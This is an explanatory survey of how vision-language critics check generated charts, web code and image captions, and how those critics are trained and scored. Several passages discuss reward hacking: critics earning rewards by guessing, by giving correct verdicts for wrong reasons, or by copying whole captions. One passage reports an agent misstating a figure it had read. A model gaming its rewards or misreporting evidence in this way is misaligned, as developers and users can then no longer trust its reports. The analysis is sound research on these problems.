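Liu and colleagues found that a training step took 9 minutes with text rules, about 10 with their VLM critic and more than 14 with DINO. DINO was slowest even though its model has only 0.3 billion parameters and the critic has 8 billion, because the DINO method cuts each high-resolution image into many patches to make the score more precise and must process them all. These figures don't include training the critic itself.

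### A critic that skips the rendering

Besides taking time, rendering in a browser prevents a neural network from learning in the usual way, by passing the error back through each step of the computation. Soselia and colleagues therefore trained a critic, ViCR, to predict how similar two web pages will look without rendering either of them.

ViCR is a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and reads only text. It takes the generated code followed by the original page's code and predicts which of four ranges the IoU will fall into: below 0.23, from 0.23 to 0.42, from 0.42 to 0.77, or above 0.77. To make the training labels, the team opened the pages in a browser and measured the overlap. Generators trained with ViCR improved their average IoU from 0.64 to 0.79.

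The improvement seems to have come from the visual labels. When cross-entropy, a measure of how well a model predicts the reference text, replaced IoU, the generator did not improve notably. ViCR's main advantage over an ordinary text score is that it can learn that two different programs draw the same page.

But ViCR can't check a new screenshot, because it needs the original page's code. It may also avoid less rendering than its name suggests, because the published training rule appears to use each attempt's true IoU range, and finding that range requires rendering the attempt. The main test pages were also very simple, with one to six shapes and a word of text in each. On a real page, the critic would have to predict the combined effect of style sheets, scripts and screen size, which is close to what a browser does. And if rendering and a full visual critic together add only about a minute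 to a training step, as the timings from Liu and colleagues suggest, there is less reason to avoid rendering.

### Failed and inconsistent renders

A program can finish normally and still leave a blank page, so in *IChart2Code*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues test whether the page loads offline, runs without critical errors and displays a chart that isn't blank. Of the 1,508 programs written by four models, 19.1 percent failed these tests. The failure rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 42 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

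A program that fails any of these tests gets zero for everything else. *ChartEditor* similarly multiplies its score by 0 if the code doesn't run. A program with one missing bracket therefore scores no better than an empty file, whereas a text score would still count the parts that were right.

The same code can also produce different pictures on different computers. If a font is missing, the computer substitutes another, and a label that used to fit may run into its neighbor. A pixel comparison counts these differences as errors. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by telling the model that labels their chart pairs to ignore tiny differences, such as those in anti-aliasing, the smoothing of jagged edges. For tables, their critic reports errors in layout, text and numbers but not style, which makes sense because Markdown can't reproduce the typography of a printed table.

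The labeling instructions describe both pictures in each chart pair as made with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Charts from other sources, such as a spreadsheet or an old journal, may be harder for the critic because their default fonts, margins and colors are different. A critic trained on Matplotlib pairs might report many style errors when comparing an output with such a chart, and some of these would be hard for the generator to fix.

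### Code that looks right and behaves wrongly

A matching picture doesn't guarantee a correct program. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of code generation from images, lists wrong chart data, SVG shapes that nobody can edit and broken buttons among the faults that visual similarity can hide. For the bicycle chart, a program could halve all the sales figures and hard-code axis labels that show double the plotted values. The picture would then match the source perfectly even though the data in the code was wrong. Giving the critic the code as well might reveal the error, but the critic might also object to correct programs that are merely unusual.

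A single picture can't show every state of an interactive chart. In one example from *IChart2Code*, a redrawn heatmap closely resembles the original, but hovering over a cell brings up a box with the wrong contents. Of the 1,220 programs that ran, 27.8 percent failed at least one check of this kind. Comparing still pictures remains worthwhile, since 41.3 percent failed at least one check of their initial appearance.

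Zhang, Zheng and colleagues test behavior with a tool that operates a browser automatically. Each check specifies an action, its target and the expected result. The tool hovers or clicks, then records the new picture and any changes in the page's state, and a VLM decides whether the result is right. The expected results come from written instructions and the chart's data files, since the source image alone, such as a screenshot of a heatmap, doesn't show what each hidden box should contain.

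The image-to-code survey by Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguishes the goal of reproducing the picture from that of producing the behavior it implies. A critic that compares one rendering with one source image can check only whether the picture was reproduced.

### Redrawing a photograph from its caption

A text-to-image model draws a new picture from the caption, and the critic compares this picture with the original photograph. No program can redraw a photograph exactly from a description, so this is the closest substitute.

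Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *RICO* that comparing two images is easier than comparing a text with an image, because missing details become visible. Suppose a caption of the bicycle shop doesn't mention the color of the door. The text-to-image model still has to give the door a color, and if the door is green in the source image but red in the rendered one, the critic can see that the caption left something out. In *RICO*, FLUX.1-dev generates an image from the caption. GPT-4o then receives both images and the caption, lists the discrepancies and revises the caption.

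Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 images by asking questions that a good caption should answer. On questions about color, the original captions scored 44.3. They scored 51.3 after human editing, 53.0 after GPT-4o edited them without a redrawn picture, and 65.5 after one round of *RICO*. The redrawn picture may not account for all of the improvement, because the *RICO* prompt also lists eight aspects to check and requires a written analysis. In a separate test, leaving out the analysis lowered overall accuracy from 59.0 to 50.4.

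Redrawing may be better at finding omissions than hallucinations. With captions from Qwen2-VL, two rounds of *RICO* raised accuracy on the question benchmark from 42.0 to 59.0, but raised the score on Amber, a hallucination benchmark, only from 59.7 to 62.2. But captions from the older LLaVA-1.5 gained 15 points on Amber, perhaps because they started with more errors.

Other projects use the redrawn picture to score captions. *Panoptic Captioning* (2025) treats its resemblance to the original as a rough sign that the caption is complete, and *CycleCap* (2026) trains captioning models with a reward for similarity. *Perception in Reflection* (2025) redraws images from their captions with DALL-E 3 and compares embeddings. Captions from LLaVA-1.5 got a DINO similarity of 40.6 out of 100, and captions from an improved version of the model got 42.2. With CLIP, the scores were 67.4 and 67.9. A faulty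 chart can score above 99 on this scale, so much of the difference between the photographs and their redrawn versions presumably comes from the drawing, not the captions. An average over many images may still show which model writes better captions, but for a single caption, a gap of a point or two could easily be chance.

The drawing step can make the critic report false errors or miss real ones. If the caption correctly puts the bench to the right of the door but the text-to-image model draws it on the left, the critic may mark the caption wrong. If the caption doesn't say the door is green but the model happens to draw it green, the critic misses the omission. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) reports several such problems. Its text-to-image model sometimes shifts or mirrors the scene at random, which looks like a position error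 in the caption. Text and diagrams are unreliable because the model has to draw them legibly before the critic can read them. A simplified drawing can even be easier to judge than a faithful one, so a caption that omits details may score higher than it should.

Drawing the same caption several times would help to separate these causes. If the door changes color between drawings, the caption probably doesn't specify it. If the bench is on the wrong side every time, the error is more likely to be in the caption, although an image model can also repeat its own mistakes, such as garbling shop signs. Repetition multiplies the computation, and even a single round of *RICO* requires generating an image and calling a large VLM. The *Reconstruction-Based Framework* paper notes that nobody has yet measured how well its scores agree with detailed human assessments of captions.

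## What the critic's error report contains

A critic that has found a difference still has to record it in a form that a person or another program can use. Visual-ERM, the critic that Liu and colleagues trained to compare redrawn images with their originals, writes its reports in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A correct report on the redrawn bicycle chart would look roughly like this:

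```json
{
  "structure_error_count": 0,
  "data_error_count": 1,
  "text_error_count": 2,
  "style_error_count": 0,
  "errors": [
    {"category": "data_error", "severity": 3,
     "location": "March bar",
     "description": "Reaches 60; reaches 40 in the original."},
    {"category": "text_error", "severity": 2,
     "location": "Legend",
     "description": "Extra entry '2024'; the original has only '2025'."},
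    {"category": "text_error", "severity": 2,
     "location": "Vertical axis",
     "description": "The label 'Bicycles sold' is missing."}
  ]
}
```

Structure errors are mistakes in the overall composition of the figure, such as a pie chart in place of a bar chart or a missing subplot. Data errors are mistakes in what the chart plots, such as a bar of the wrong height or an extra line. Text errors can occur in any visible writing, including tick labels and legend entries, and style errors cover colors, markers and gridlines. The four counts can be computed from the list, but they give a program an easy way to spot a malformed report. The report for a perfect copy has four zeros and an empty list.

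Visual-ERM uses different categories for other kinds of image. For tables, it reports layout, text and numeric errors. For SVG drawings, it reports errors in structure, shape, style, and text or symbols, plus an "other" category. The mix of errors varies a lot by image type. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, 619 of the 1,374 chart errors are style errors and only 62 are structure errors, while text errors make up about two-thirds of the table errors. The SVG drawings have 360 shape errors and 12 text or symbol errors.

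### Suggested fixes and boxes

*FIGMA2CODE* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter format for checking web pages generated from Figma files, which designers use to lay out websites and apps. For each problem, the critic gives an issue type, a description and a suggested fix. If nothing is wrong, it returns an empty list. For the bicycle chart's missing axis label, the type would be "Missing Content" and the suggestion might be to add the command `plt.ylabel("Bicycles sold")`. The critic can suggest a specific command because it receives the code as well as the pictures, whereas Visual-ERM receives only the pictures.

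The format has no severity field, so a slightly wrong shade of blue looks as important as a missing menu, and the revising model is instructed to address every issue on the list. The critic and the reviser are the same model with different prompts, so the check is a form of self-verification.

A critic can also draw a box around the faulty region. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks a generated image against its written prompt, with no source image. When the image is wrong, the verifier draws boxes around the faulty regions and writes an instruction to add, delete or modify something. They argue that boxes help most when an image contains several similar objects, which are hard to tell apart in words.

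A box around the March bar could mean that its height, color or position is wrong, so the report needs the editing instruction as well. A critic that compares two pictures also has to specify which one the box belongs to. If the wrong March bar has stretched the axis, coordinates from one picture would be slightly off in the other. Boxes are convenient for training critics, though, because a program can easily score a box by its overlap with the correct one.

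### Categories for descriptions

The detector in *Beyond Seeing* reports objects, attributes and relationships. Counts and text in the image are also common sources of error, but they don't always get their own categories. The hallucination survey by Chen and colleagues puts wrong counts at the object level, along with wrong object types and locations. It puts errors in color, shape and posture at the attribute level, and errors in relationships and events at the scene level. It has no category for text in the image.

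For a photograph of the bicycle shop, the five kinds of error might look like this.

| Category | Wrong claim | When looking settles it | When it takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | There is a dog by the door | The doorway is clearly empty | A dark shape could be a dog or a bag |
| Attribute | The door is red | The door is bright green | The claim is that the door looks old |
| Relation | The bench is left of the door | Both are in plain view | The claim is that the bench is near the door |
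| Count | Five bicycles are outside | Four stand apart from each other | The bicycles overlap in a rack |
| Text | The sign reads "Open" | The sign clearly reads "Closed" | Glare covers half the letters |

Whether an error needs judgment therefore depends more on the wording of the claim and the quality of the image than on the error's category. Relation errors probably need judgment most often, because relations include actions and events. For example, a photograph of a man standing beside a bicycle may not show whether he is about to buy it.

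These categories suit photographs better than charts. The height of the March bar is an attribute, but reading it as 60 also involves the bar's relation to the axis. If the top of the bar falls between two gridlines, readings of 39 and 41 may both be reasonable, so the critic needs a tolerance to judge whether a reading is wrong. Visual-ERM's "data error" category avoids the choice between attribute and relation, but the critic still needs a tolerance.

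### Errors defined by the evidence

Errors can also be sorted by how the claim relates to the evidence. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, do this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating a web browser. Their Universal Verifier compares an agent's claims and actions with screenshots of the pages it visited. It uses three main definitions:

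- A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with the screenshots.
- A fabrication is a claim with no basis in the evidence, such as a price that appears in none of the screenshots.
- An omission is a failure to look at everything the task required. An agent looking for the best hockey team in a conference might check only one of its two divisions.

In one case, a user asked an agent to research an image-captioning model. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8 percent on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but reported 6.2 percent. This is a contradiction because the agent had seen a page with the right figure. If none of the pages had given a figure, the same sentence would have been a fabrication. The distinction helps developers because a contradiction may point to poor reading, and a fabrication to a tendency to make up missing information.

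"Omission" means something different here than it does for descriptions. The hockey answer may look complete, and may even be correct, but the agent hasn't seen enough to know. Rosset and colleagues also don't count some conclusions as errors. For example, if the agent has checked a business's pages and found no way to book, it may report that online booking isn't available.

The same distinctions apply to descriptions of images. A March value of 60 contradicts the bicycle chart, while "the shop sells mostly road bikes" is a fabrication. A critic that separates the two could report both without treating them as equally serious.

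### What each field is for

| Critic | Category | Location | Severity | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-ERM, for charts | Structure, data, text or style | Short phrase | 1 to 3 | None |
| *Beyond Seeing* | Object, attribute or relationship | The offending words | 1 to 3 | None |
| Figma critic | Layout, styling, missing content and others | None | None | Change to the code |
| OmniVerifier-M1 | None | Box | None | Add, delete or modify |
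| Universal Verifier | Seven types of failure | Step number | Points lost | None |

The category helps developers diagnose a generator's weaknesses across many outputs. On the Online-Mind2Web web tasks, the Universal Verifier found 0.88 execution and strategy failures per task for GPT-5, compared with 0.40 hallucinations. On WebVoyager, another set of web tasks, the figures were 0.38 and 0.42. A developer trying to improve GPT-5's results on Online-Mind2Web should probably work on execution and strategy before hallucinations.

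The error's location lets a person check the finding quickly and shows the reviser where to make the change. It saves the most work when there is a lot to search. Rosset and colleagues give 47 screenshots as typical for one agent task, and without a location, a person might have to look through all of them to find one wrong number.

The severity rating lets a program give serious errors more weight than trivial ones when it ranks outputs or turns the report into a reward. The suggested fix is for the reviser, and it can be wrong even when the description is right. A critic might correctly notice that the axis label is missing, then misread the original and suggest "Bicycles made". Keeping the description and the suggestion in separate fields lets the reviser accept one and reject the other.

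The report formats of Visual-ERM and the Figma critic have no field for confidence, and the detector's instructions in *Beyond Seeing* rule one out. A doubtful finding therefore looks the same as an obvious one. Some reports may also omit errors, because a labeling template in *Beyond Seeing* limits the number of flagged sentences to three for answers that involve complex reasoning. When a report reaches that limit, the other sentences may still contain errors.

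### One mistake listed several times

If the wrong March value stretches the vertical axis, a critic could report the March bar, the axis range and the three shortened bars as separate errors. If it gave the last two a severity of 3 each, the chart's total would rise from 7 to 13, even though changing one number in the code would fix all three.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues also seems to count one error twice. For the 3D bar chart whose bars peak at about 90 instead of 120, one entry covers the incorrect bar heights and axis range, and another describes the relative sizes of the data as completely wrong. Each has a severity of 3. The chart's total is 9, but it would be 6 if the two entries describe the same error.

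Rosset and colleagues found the same problem in their verifier's rubrics, which list requirements worth a few points each. An early mistake could cost the agent points on every later requirement that depended on it. They now judge each step by the information the agent had at the time. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands, then look up his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier penalized the agent for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

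A chart critic could follow the same rule by reporting the March bar as the error and the axis range as its consequence. But a critic that sees only the pictures can't tell whether the plotting library chose the range or the generator set it explicitly. If the generator set it, correcting the March value would leave the axis wrong.

### Errors that fit two categories

Liu and colleagues define an incorrect legend entry as a text error and an extra data series as a data error. If the invented "2024" entry came with a second set of bars, the critic could file the problem under either category or report it twice. The instructions require exactly one category for each error, but they don't include a rule for choosing between two that fit.

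In a similar case, the table annotations categorize the same substitution, a letter O for a zero, in two ways. In one table, it occurs in a capacity of "11-50" megawatts, and the annotation lists a numeric error of severity 1. In another, it occurs in the column heading "Year h = 0", and the annotation lists a text error of severity 2. Either category is defensible in both tables, but a critic that chose differently from the annotation would lose credit for a correct finding, because the benchmark matches a critic's errors to the annotated ones only within the same category.

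### Severity without shared anchors

Liu and colleagues rate severity from 1 to 3 and give examples for each level. A slightly different shade of a color is a 1, a missing axis label is a 2, and a reversed trend is a 3. *Beyond Seeing* also uses a scale from 1 to 3, but defines the levels differently, by how much the error changes a reader's understanding of the scene. One wrong digit in a phone number on the shop's sign hardly changes that understanding, even though it makes the number useless to anyone who wants to call.

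Anchors don't guarantee consistent ratings either. In the annotation for the geothermal table, the heading "EGS Projec", which lacks its last letter, has a severity of 2, while a depth that reads "B.3" instead of 4.3 has only a 1. The depth error is more serious, because readers can fill in the missing letter themselves but would need the original table to recover the depth.

Visual-ERM's score is the sum of the error severities, whereas *Beyond Seeing* uses their average. Suppose a description has three errors with severities of 3, 2 and 2. The sum is 7 and the average is 2.33. Three more errors of severity 1 would raise the sum to 10 but lower the average to 1.67, so the worse description would look better by the average. The average is a reasonable measure of how serious a typical error is, but not of how bad the whole description is.

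A concrete question may work better than a general instruction to be lenient about small faults. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent revise their verifier's prompts, and one of the agent's more helpful changes was to ask whether a reasonable user would find the output useful. This fixed at least ten cases where the verifier had treated a minor issue as a critical failure.

We don't know how consistently people would assign these categories and severities. Liu and colleagues had three models annotate the benchmark pairs independently before human reviewers merged the results, but they don't report how often the annotations agreed. *Beyond Seeing* doesn't report an agreement rate either, and it warns that its severity scale is not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

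The closest evidence comes from Rosset and colleagues, who had two people judge each of about 100 agent tasks. The judges agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 80 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.57. They also scored how well the agent had carried out each task from 0 to 1, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average. Their agreement on whether a score reached 0.8 was lower, with a kappa of only 0.36. Severity ratings may be similarly unreliable because they also require people to judge degree, though rating a single error in a chart is a much smaller task.

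### Where to put an omission

When a description leaves something out, the critic has no words to mark. A report on a redrawn picture can often name the nearest thing that does exist, as "Vertical axis" does for the missing label. The Figma critic has a "Missing Content" type and needs no location. A critic that uses boxes can combine "add" with a box around the place where the missing object belongs.

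A more general solution is to give the location in the source image. A box around the words "Bicycles sold" in the original chart would show what is missing, whether the output is a redrawn chart or a description. A person could easily check the report by reading the words in the box and looking for them in the output.

Reports that give locations only in the output can fail when a whole region is missing. While preparing Visual-ERM's training data, Liu and colleagues discarded proposed errors that referred to regions absent from the generated picture. This filter should remove many imaginary errors. But if the generator left out the right-hand subplot, the filter could also discard a correct report that gives the location as "right subplot".

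## How critics are trained

To learn to report errors, a critic needs many examples of wrong outputs with the errors marked. Developers can insert errors into correct outputs, collect mistakes that models make on their own, or pay people to find errors.

### Where the labeled errors come from

Controlled corruption, which means damaging correct outputs on purpose, takes little work because the edit is also the label. For example, a developer can take a program that draws the bicycle chart correctly, change the March value from 40 to 60 and redraw the chart. The developer then knows what is wrong, where it is and what the right value was. A language model can make such edits in bulk. In *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 384,000 images with human-written captions and had GPT-4 change one detail at a time, producing 875,000 altered captions.

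The labels are accurate only if the original human captions are, and some of those captions contain mistakes. *ViCrit* corrects these in its test set, but the only filtering it describes for the training set is removing broken image links. A critic that pointed out a genuine mistake in a training caption would get no credit.

A bigger problem is that errors inserted by editing may not resemble real ones. A generator might put the March bar at 60 because it misread the chart, whereas an editing model that can't see the image picks a detail to change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *DetailVerifyBench* that such edits are often physically implausible or easy to spot from the text alone. A critic trained on them could learn to flag odd sentences without using the image.

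To prevent this, they showed each edited caption to GPT-5.2 without the image, deleted any errors it caught, and told the editing model why GPT-5.2 had caught them. They ran this loop twice. The remaining errors were much easier to find than real ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro found 66 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the inserted errors, but only 12 percent of those in errors that a related model, Gemini-3-Pro, had made when describing the images. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 70 and 16 percent.

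For color errors alone, Gemini-3.1-Pro found 73 percent of the inserted tokens and 11 percent of the real ones, so a different mix of error types doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the loop removes only errors that can be detected from the text alone. The remaining inserted errors can still involve details that any VLM recognizes easily, while real errors occur where a strong VLM has already failed.

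Sampling avoids this problem by collecting the mistakes a model makes on images. But nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, and a good model makes too few on easy images. Only 26 percent of Gemini-3-Pro's captions for nature photographs contained an error, compared with 90 percent for film posters. To get more mistakes, developers can use a weaker model or make the task harder. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) makes the task harder by adding random noise to the photographs, or by asking the model to describe the scene and then add things that could plausibly be there. The second method will mostly produce invented objects, so it is a poor source of misread numbers.

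People can label real mistakes, but their labor is expensive. For *DetailVerifyBench*, a professional annotation company corrected Gemini-3-Pro's captions, keeping the original wording as far as possible. A program then compared the two versions and marked the changed words. The company charged 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for a correct one, or about 15 yuan on average. At that rate, labeling the 340,000 image pairs used to train Visual-ERM would have cost about 5 million yuan. This helps explain why people often check the test set while models label the training data.

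### Imitating annotated reports

Liu and colleagues combined edited and sampled errors to train Visual-ERM. They began with charts, tables and SVG drawings for which they had the correct code or markup, then took these steps:

1. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct inserted errors into the correct code. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, also tried to write code for some of the images and made its own mistakes.
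2. A renderer drew each faulty version, and the team paired the result with the original picture.
3. GPT-5-mini compared the two pictures and wrote an error report.
4. Automatic checks discarded proposed errors in regions missing from the faulty picture and errors inconsistent with the structure of the correct code.
5. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to produce the same reports from the same pairs of pictures.

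The result was 104,000 chart pairs, 125,000 table pairs and 111,000 SVG pairs.

GPT-5-mini annotated even the pairs with inserted errors, where the team already knew what had changed in the code. This makes some sense because the critic has to report what it can see, which may not match the code edit. Changing the March value to 60 may also stretch the axis, and some edits may have no visible effect. But relying on GPT-5-mini gives up the main advantage of controlled corruption, which is a label that doesn't depend on anyone spotting the error. The check against the correct code covers only structure, so it could easily miss a wrong value that GPT-5-mini had overlooked.

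In the last step, the model learns to predict the report one token at a time. For one pair of pictures, the loss is

L = −[log p(a_1) + log p(a_2) + … + log p(a_T)]

where a_1 to a_T are the tokens of GPT-5-mini's report, and p(a_t) is the probability that the model gives to token a_t after seeing both pictures and the tokens before it. Suppose the report rates the March bar's error as a 3. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 at that point, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Three passes through the data in batches of 32 come to about 32,000 updates.

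One critic learned all three kinds of image, apparently without losing much on any of them. On VC-RewardBench, the team's test of error reports, a critic trained only on charts had an F1 of 40.1 on charts and 17.2 on tables, counting reported errors as positives. The critic trained on all three kinds scored 39.9 on charts and 56.4 on tables.

The sampled mistakes have an advantage because they come from the model used as the generator in most of the team's later experiments, so the critic trains on the kind of errors it will meet, at least at first. As the generator improves, its remaining errors may look less like the ones in the training set. Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs came from editing and how many from sampling, or what happens when either source is left out, so we don't know how much the sampled errors helped.

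### Learning from better and worse critiques

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, used only inserted errors. They took image questions with known answers and had GPT-4o add one to five false details to each answer. Three smaller VLMs (GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V) then wrote critiques of the altered answers. The team scored the critiques and paired better ones with worse ones, rather than having a model write an ideal report.

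The main part of the score is the Jaccard index, which compares the set of inserted errors G with the set of errors C that the critique reports:

J = (number of errors in both G and C) / (number of errors in G or C or both)

Suppose GPT-4o adds three false details to an answer about the bicycle chart. If a critique finds two of them and reports nothing else, J is 2/3, or 0.67. If it finds all three but also objects to three correct details, J is 3/6, or 0.50. The index penalizes false alarms as well as missed errors because otherwise a long critique full of petty objections would score well.

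GPT-4o also grades each critique from 0 to 10, and the final score is

score = J + 0.1 × grade

Zhang and colleagues describe the grade as a regularization term, but it can add up to 1 point, as much as J itself, so GPT-4o's subjective grade can outweigh the count of errors. If GPT-4o gives the two critiques of the bicycle answer 7 and 8, the first has the higher total, 1.37 to 1.30. If it gives the second a 9 instead, the second's total rises to 1.40 and exceeds the first's.

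The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 29,012 of these preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO minimizes

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p_0(better)) − log(p(worse) / p_0(worse))])

where p is the probability that the critic in training gives to a critique, p_0 is the probability that the original model gives to it, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the critic may move from the original model, and here it is 1. At the start, p equals p_0, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better critique and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

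The preferred critique can still be incomplete. In one published example, the correct answer gives a road's speed limit as 50 miles per hour. The damaged answer gives it as 65 and adds blue bike lanes and a sign warning of wild ponies. The preferred critique only repeats these false claims in a numbered list, without stating what the speed limit sign actually shows.

Another problem with the ponies is that the edit is implausible. In another example, a market sign supported by a metal structure becomes one supported by a "giant golden octopus structure", with a clock that displays fortune cookie messages. A critic could reject most of this without looking at the image. The wrong speed limit is a much better training example because the critic has to read the sign to catch it.

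Zhang and colleagues tested the critic by giving its critiques to a generator, which then answered the question again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | No critique | Critique from an untrained critic | Critique from Critic-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 61.4 | 63.4 | 73.2 |
| MMT-Bench (varied visual tasks) | 60.4 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
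| MMBench (general questions) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |

Critic-V improved scores in 23 of 24 comparisons across three generators and eight benchmarks. In the other comparison, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MMStar, a set of questions about images, fell from 60.7 to 56.2.

These are scores for revised answers, so they don't show how many errors the critic found or how many of its objections were right. With weaker generators, the critic may also have helped by supplying the answer. On MathVista, LLaVA-v1.5-7B rose from 37.8 to 53.1 with critiques from a model whose untrained version scores 61.4 by itself. In a published example about state capitals, the critique gives the answer to the question by naming Salem as the capital of Oregon.

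### Rewarding the verdict

With reinforcement learning, a critic can write its own analysis instead of imitating someone else's, and the developers only need a way to score the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, trained OmniVerifier-7B this way. It judges whether an image matches a written prompt, answering "true" or "false", and explains what is wrong if the answer is "false". Its main use is checking pictures made by an image generator. This task differs from checking a description or a redrawn chart against a source image, but it also requires comparing text with a picture in detail.

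The 28,000 training examples come from two kinds of corruption. In one, GPT-5 writes an accurate prompt for a complex image, then changes a detail, such as an object's color or position. In the other, the prompt stays the same, but a segmentation model, SAM 2.1, outlines the objects in the image, and an image model, FLUX.1-dev, paints over one of them. If the prompt for a photograph of the bicycle shop mentions a bench by the door, painting over the bench makes the prompt false.

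The team then had another VLM, Seed 1.5-VL, judge every example ten times and kept those it judged with an accuracy of at least 0.6. This should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labeled examples that are too hard for Seed 1.5-VL, which may be the ones a critic most needs.

Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the reward

r = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0)

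Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at judging outputs on the ViVerBench benchmark from 0.570 to 0.653. Human experts scored 0.932. In separate experiments, training only on objects or only on spatial relations also improved verdicts on many other tasks, but training only on mazes helped with little else.

A critic can easily earn this reward by luck. If half the examples are true, a critic that guesses and uses the right format gets an average of 0.55. A right verdict with a wrong reason also gets the full reward. Suppose the prompt asks for a bicycle chart with the March bar at 60, and the picture shows it at 40. In one attempt, the critic answers "false" because the bar is too low. In another, it answers "false" because it miscounted the bars. Both attempts get a reward of 1, so training reinforces the miscount as much as the correct reading.

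ViVerBench provides some evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues also scored the models under a stricter rule, where a correct "false" counts only if GPT-4.1 judges that the explanation matches the reference. That score rose only from 0.523 to 0.559, so the gap between it and the score for verdicts alone doubled. On robotics tasks, the verdict score rose from 0.671 to 0.728 while the stricter score fell from 0.627 to 0.424. On charts, both scores fell. Part of the widening gap could come from the trained critic answering "false" more often, since only those answers need an explanation.

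A critic is less likely to get a reward by guessing if it must name the exact error rather than just say that the caption is wrong. In *ViCrit*, the model receives an image and an altered caption, and it gets the main reward only if it quotes the altered words. It may also quote extra words on either side, and the paper states no limit on how many. If there is no limit, a model could get the reward by copying the whole caption.

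The bigger limitation for a critic is that every training caption contains an inserted error, so the model is never trained to recognize a correct one. A critic trained only in this way might report errors in many correct captions. This matters less for general perception, which Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to improve.

### Rewarding the location

In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang and colleagues reward the critic for drawing a box around the error. They score the predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, meaning the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one.

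Suppose the true box around the March bar is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the critic draws a box of the same size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. If the critic's box is 16 pixels off, the IoU is 0.43. The reward is 1 above an IoU of 0.6 and 0 below it, so the critic gets 1 for the first box and 0 for the second.

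The threshold is stricter for small or narrow objects. If the bar were 10 pixels wide, an 8-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.11. Some errors also have no obvious location. If GPT-5 adds a dog to the prompt for a picture without one, it isn't clear where the true box should go. Painted-over objects don't have this problem, because the box marks where the object used to be.

The alternative is to reward the critic for a correct written explanation. The team had another language model, Qwen3-4B, judge whether the critic's explanation meant the same as the reference. The table compares the two rewards.

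| Starting model | Reward | ViVerBench | Time to compute one reward | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | Box | 0.661 | 0.021 ms | 8.13 min |
| OmniVerifier-7B | Explanation | 0.662 | 20.2 ms | 10.27 min |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Box | 0.671 | 0.021 ms | 8.74 min |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Explanation | 0.670 | 20.2 ms | 11.08 min |

The two rewards led to almost the same accuracy. The box reward was nearly a thousand times faster to compute, but most of a training step is spent on other work, so it shortened the whole step by only about a fifth.

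Before training, the models scored 0.650 and 0.654, so the gains were small with either reward. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gains may not come from the boxes or explanations. Training that model on verdicts alone might have produced a similar improvement, but the team reports no such run.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that boxes prevent reward hacking at its source, because a fixed formula computes the reward and persuasive wording can't raise it. This is an advantage over using a language model as judge. But a critic could still learn which objects are often altered and mark those without knowing what is wrong with them.

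### Training verdict and location separately

The results in the table come from joint training. When the image is wrong, the critic earns the main reward only if it both answers "false" and draws the right box. A lucky "false" is therefore not enough to earn that reward, but the critic also learns nothing about location whenever it gets the verdict wrong.

The alternative is to use each wrong image twice. In one copy, the critic gives a verdict and only the verdict counts. In the other, it draws a box and only the box counts. Zhang and colleagues support this with a short calculation. Let g be the training signal for location under separate training, and p the probability of a correct verdict. Joint training keeps the signal with probability p and otherwise replaces it with zero, so

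average signal = p × (average of g)

variance = p × (variance of g) + p(1 − p) × (average of g)²

If g has an average and a variance of 1, the ratio of its squared average to its variance is also 1. With p at 0.6, joint training weakens the signal by lowering the average to 0.6. The signal also becomes noisier relative to its strength, because the variance falls only to 0.84 and the ratio drops to 0.36/0.84, or about 0.43.

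The calculation assumes that verdict and location errors are unrelated, which is unlikely because an image that is hard to judge is probably also hard to mark. But the experiments lead to the same conclusion. The figures below show the share of errors that Qwen3-VL-8B located in 400 wrong images kept out of training, half synthetic and half real.

| Training | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
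| None | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Joint | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Separate | 78.0% | 72.5% |

Separate training helped verdicts much less, raising the ViVerBench score from 0.671 to 0.680. It uses larger batches because of the extra copies, but the advantage remained with equal batch sizes.

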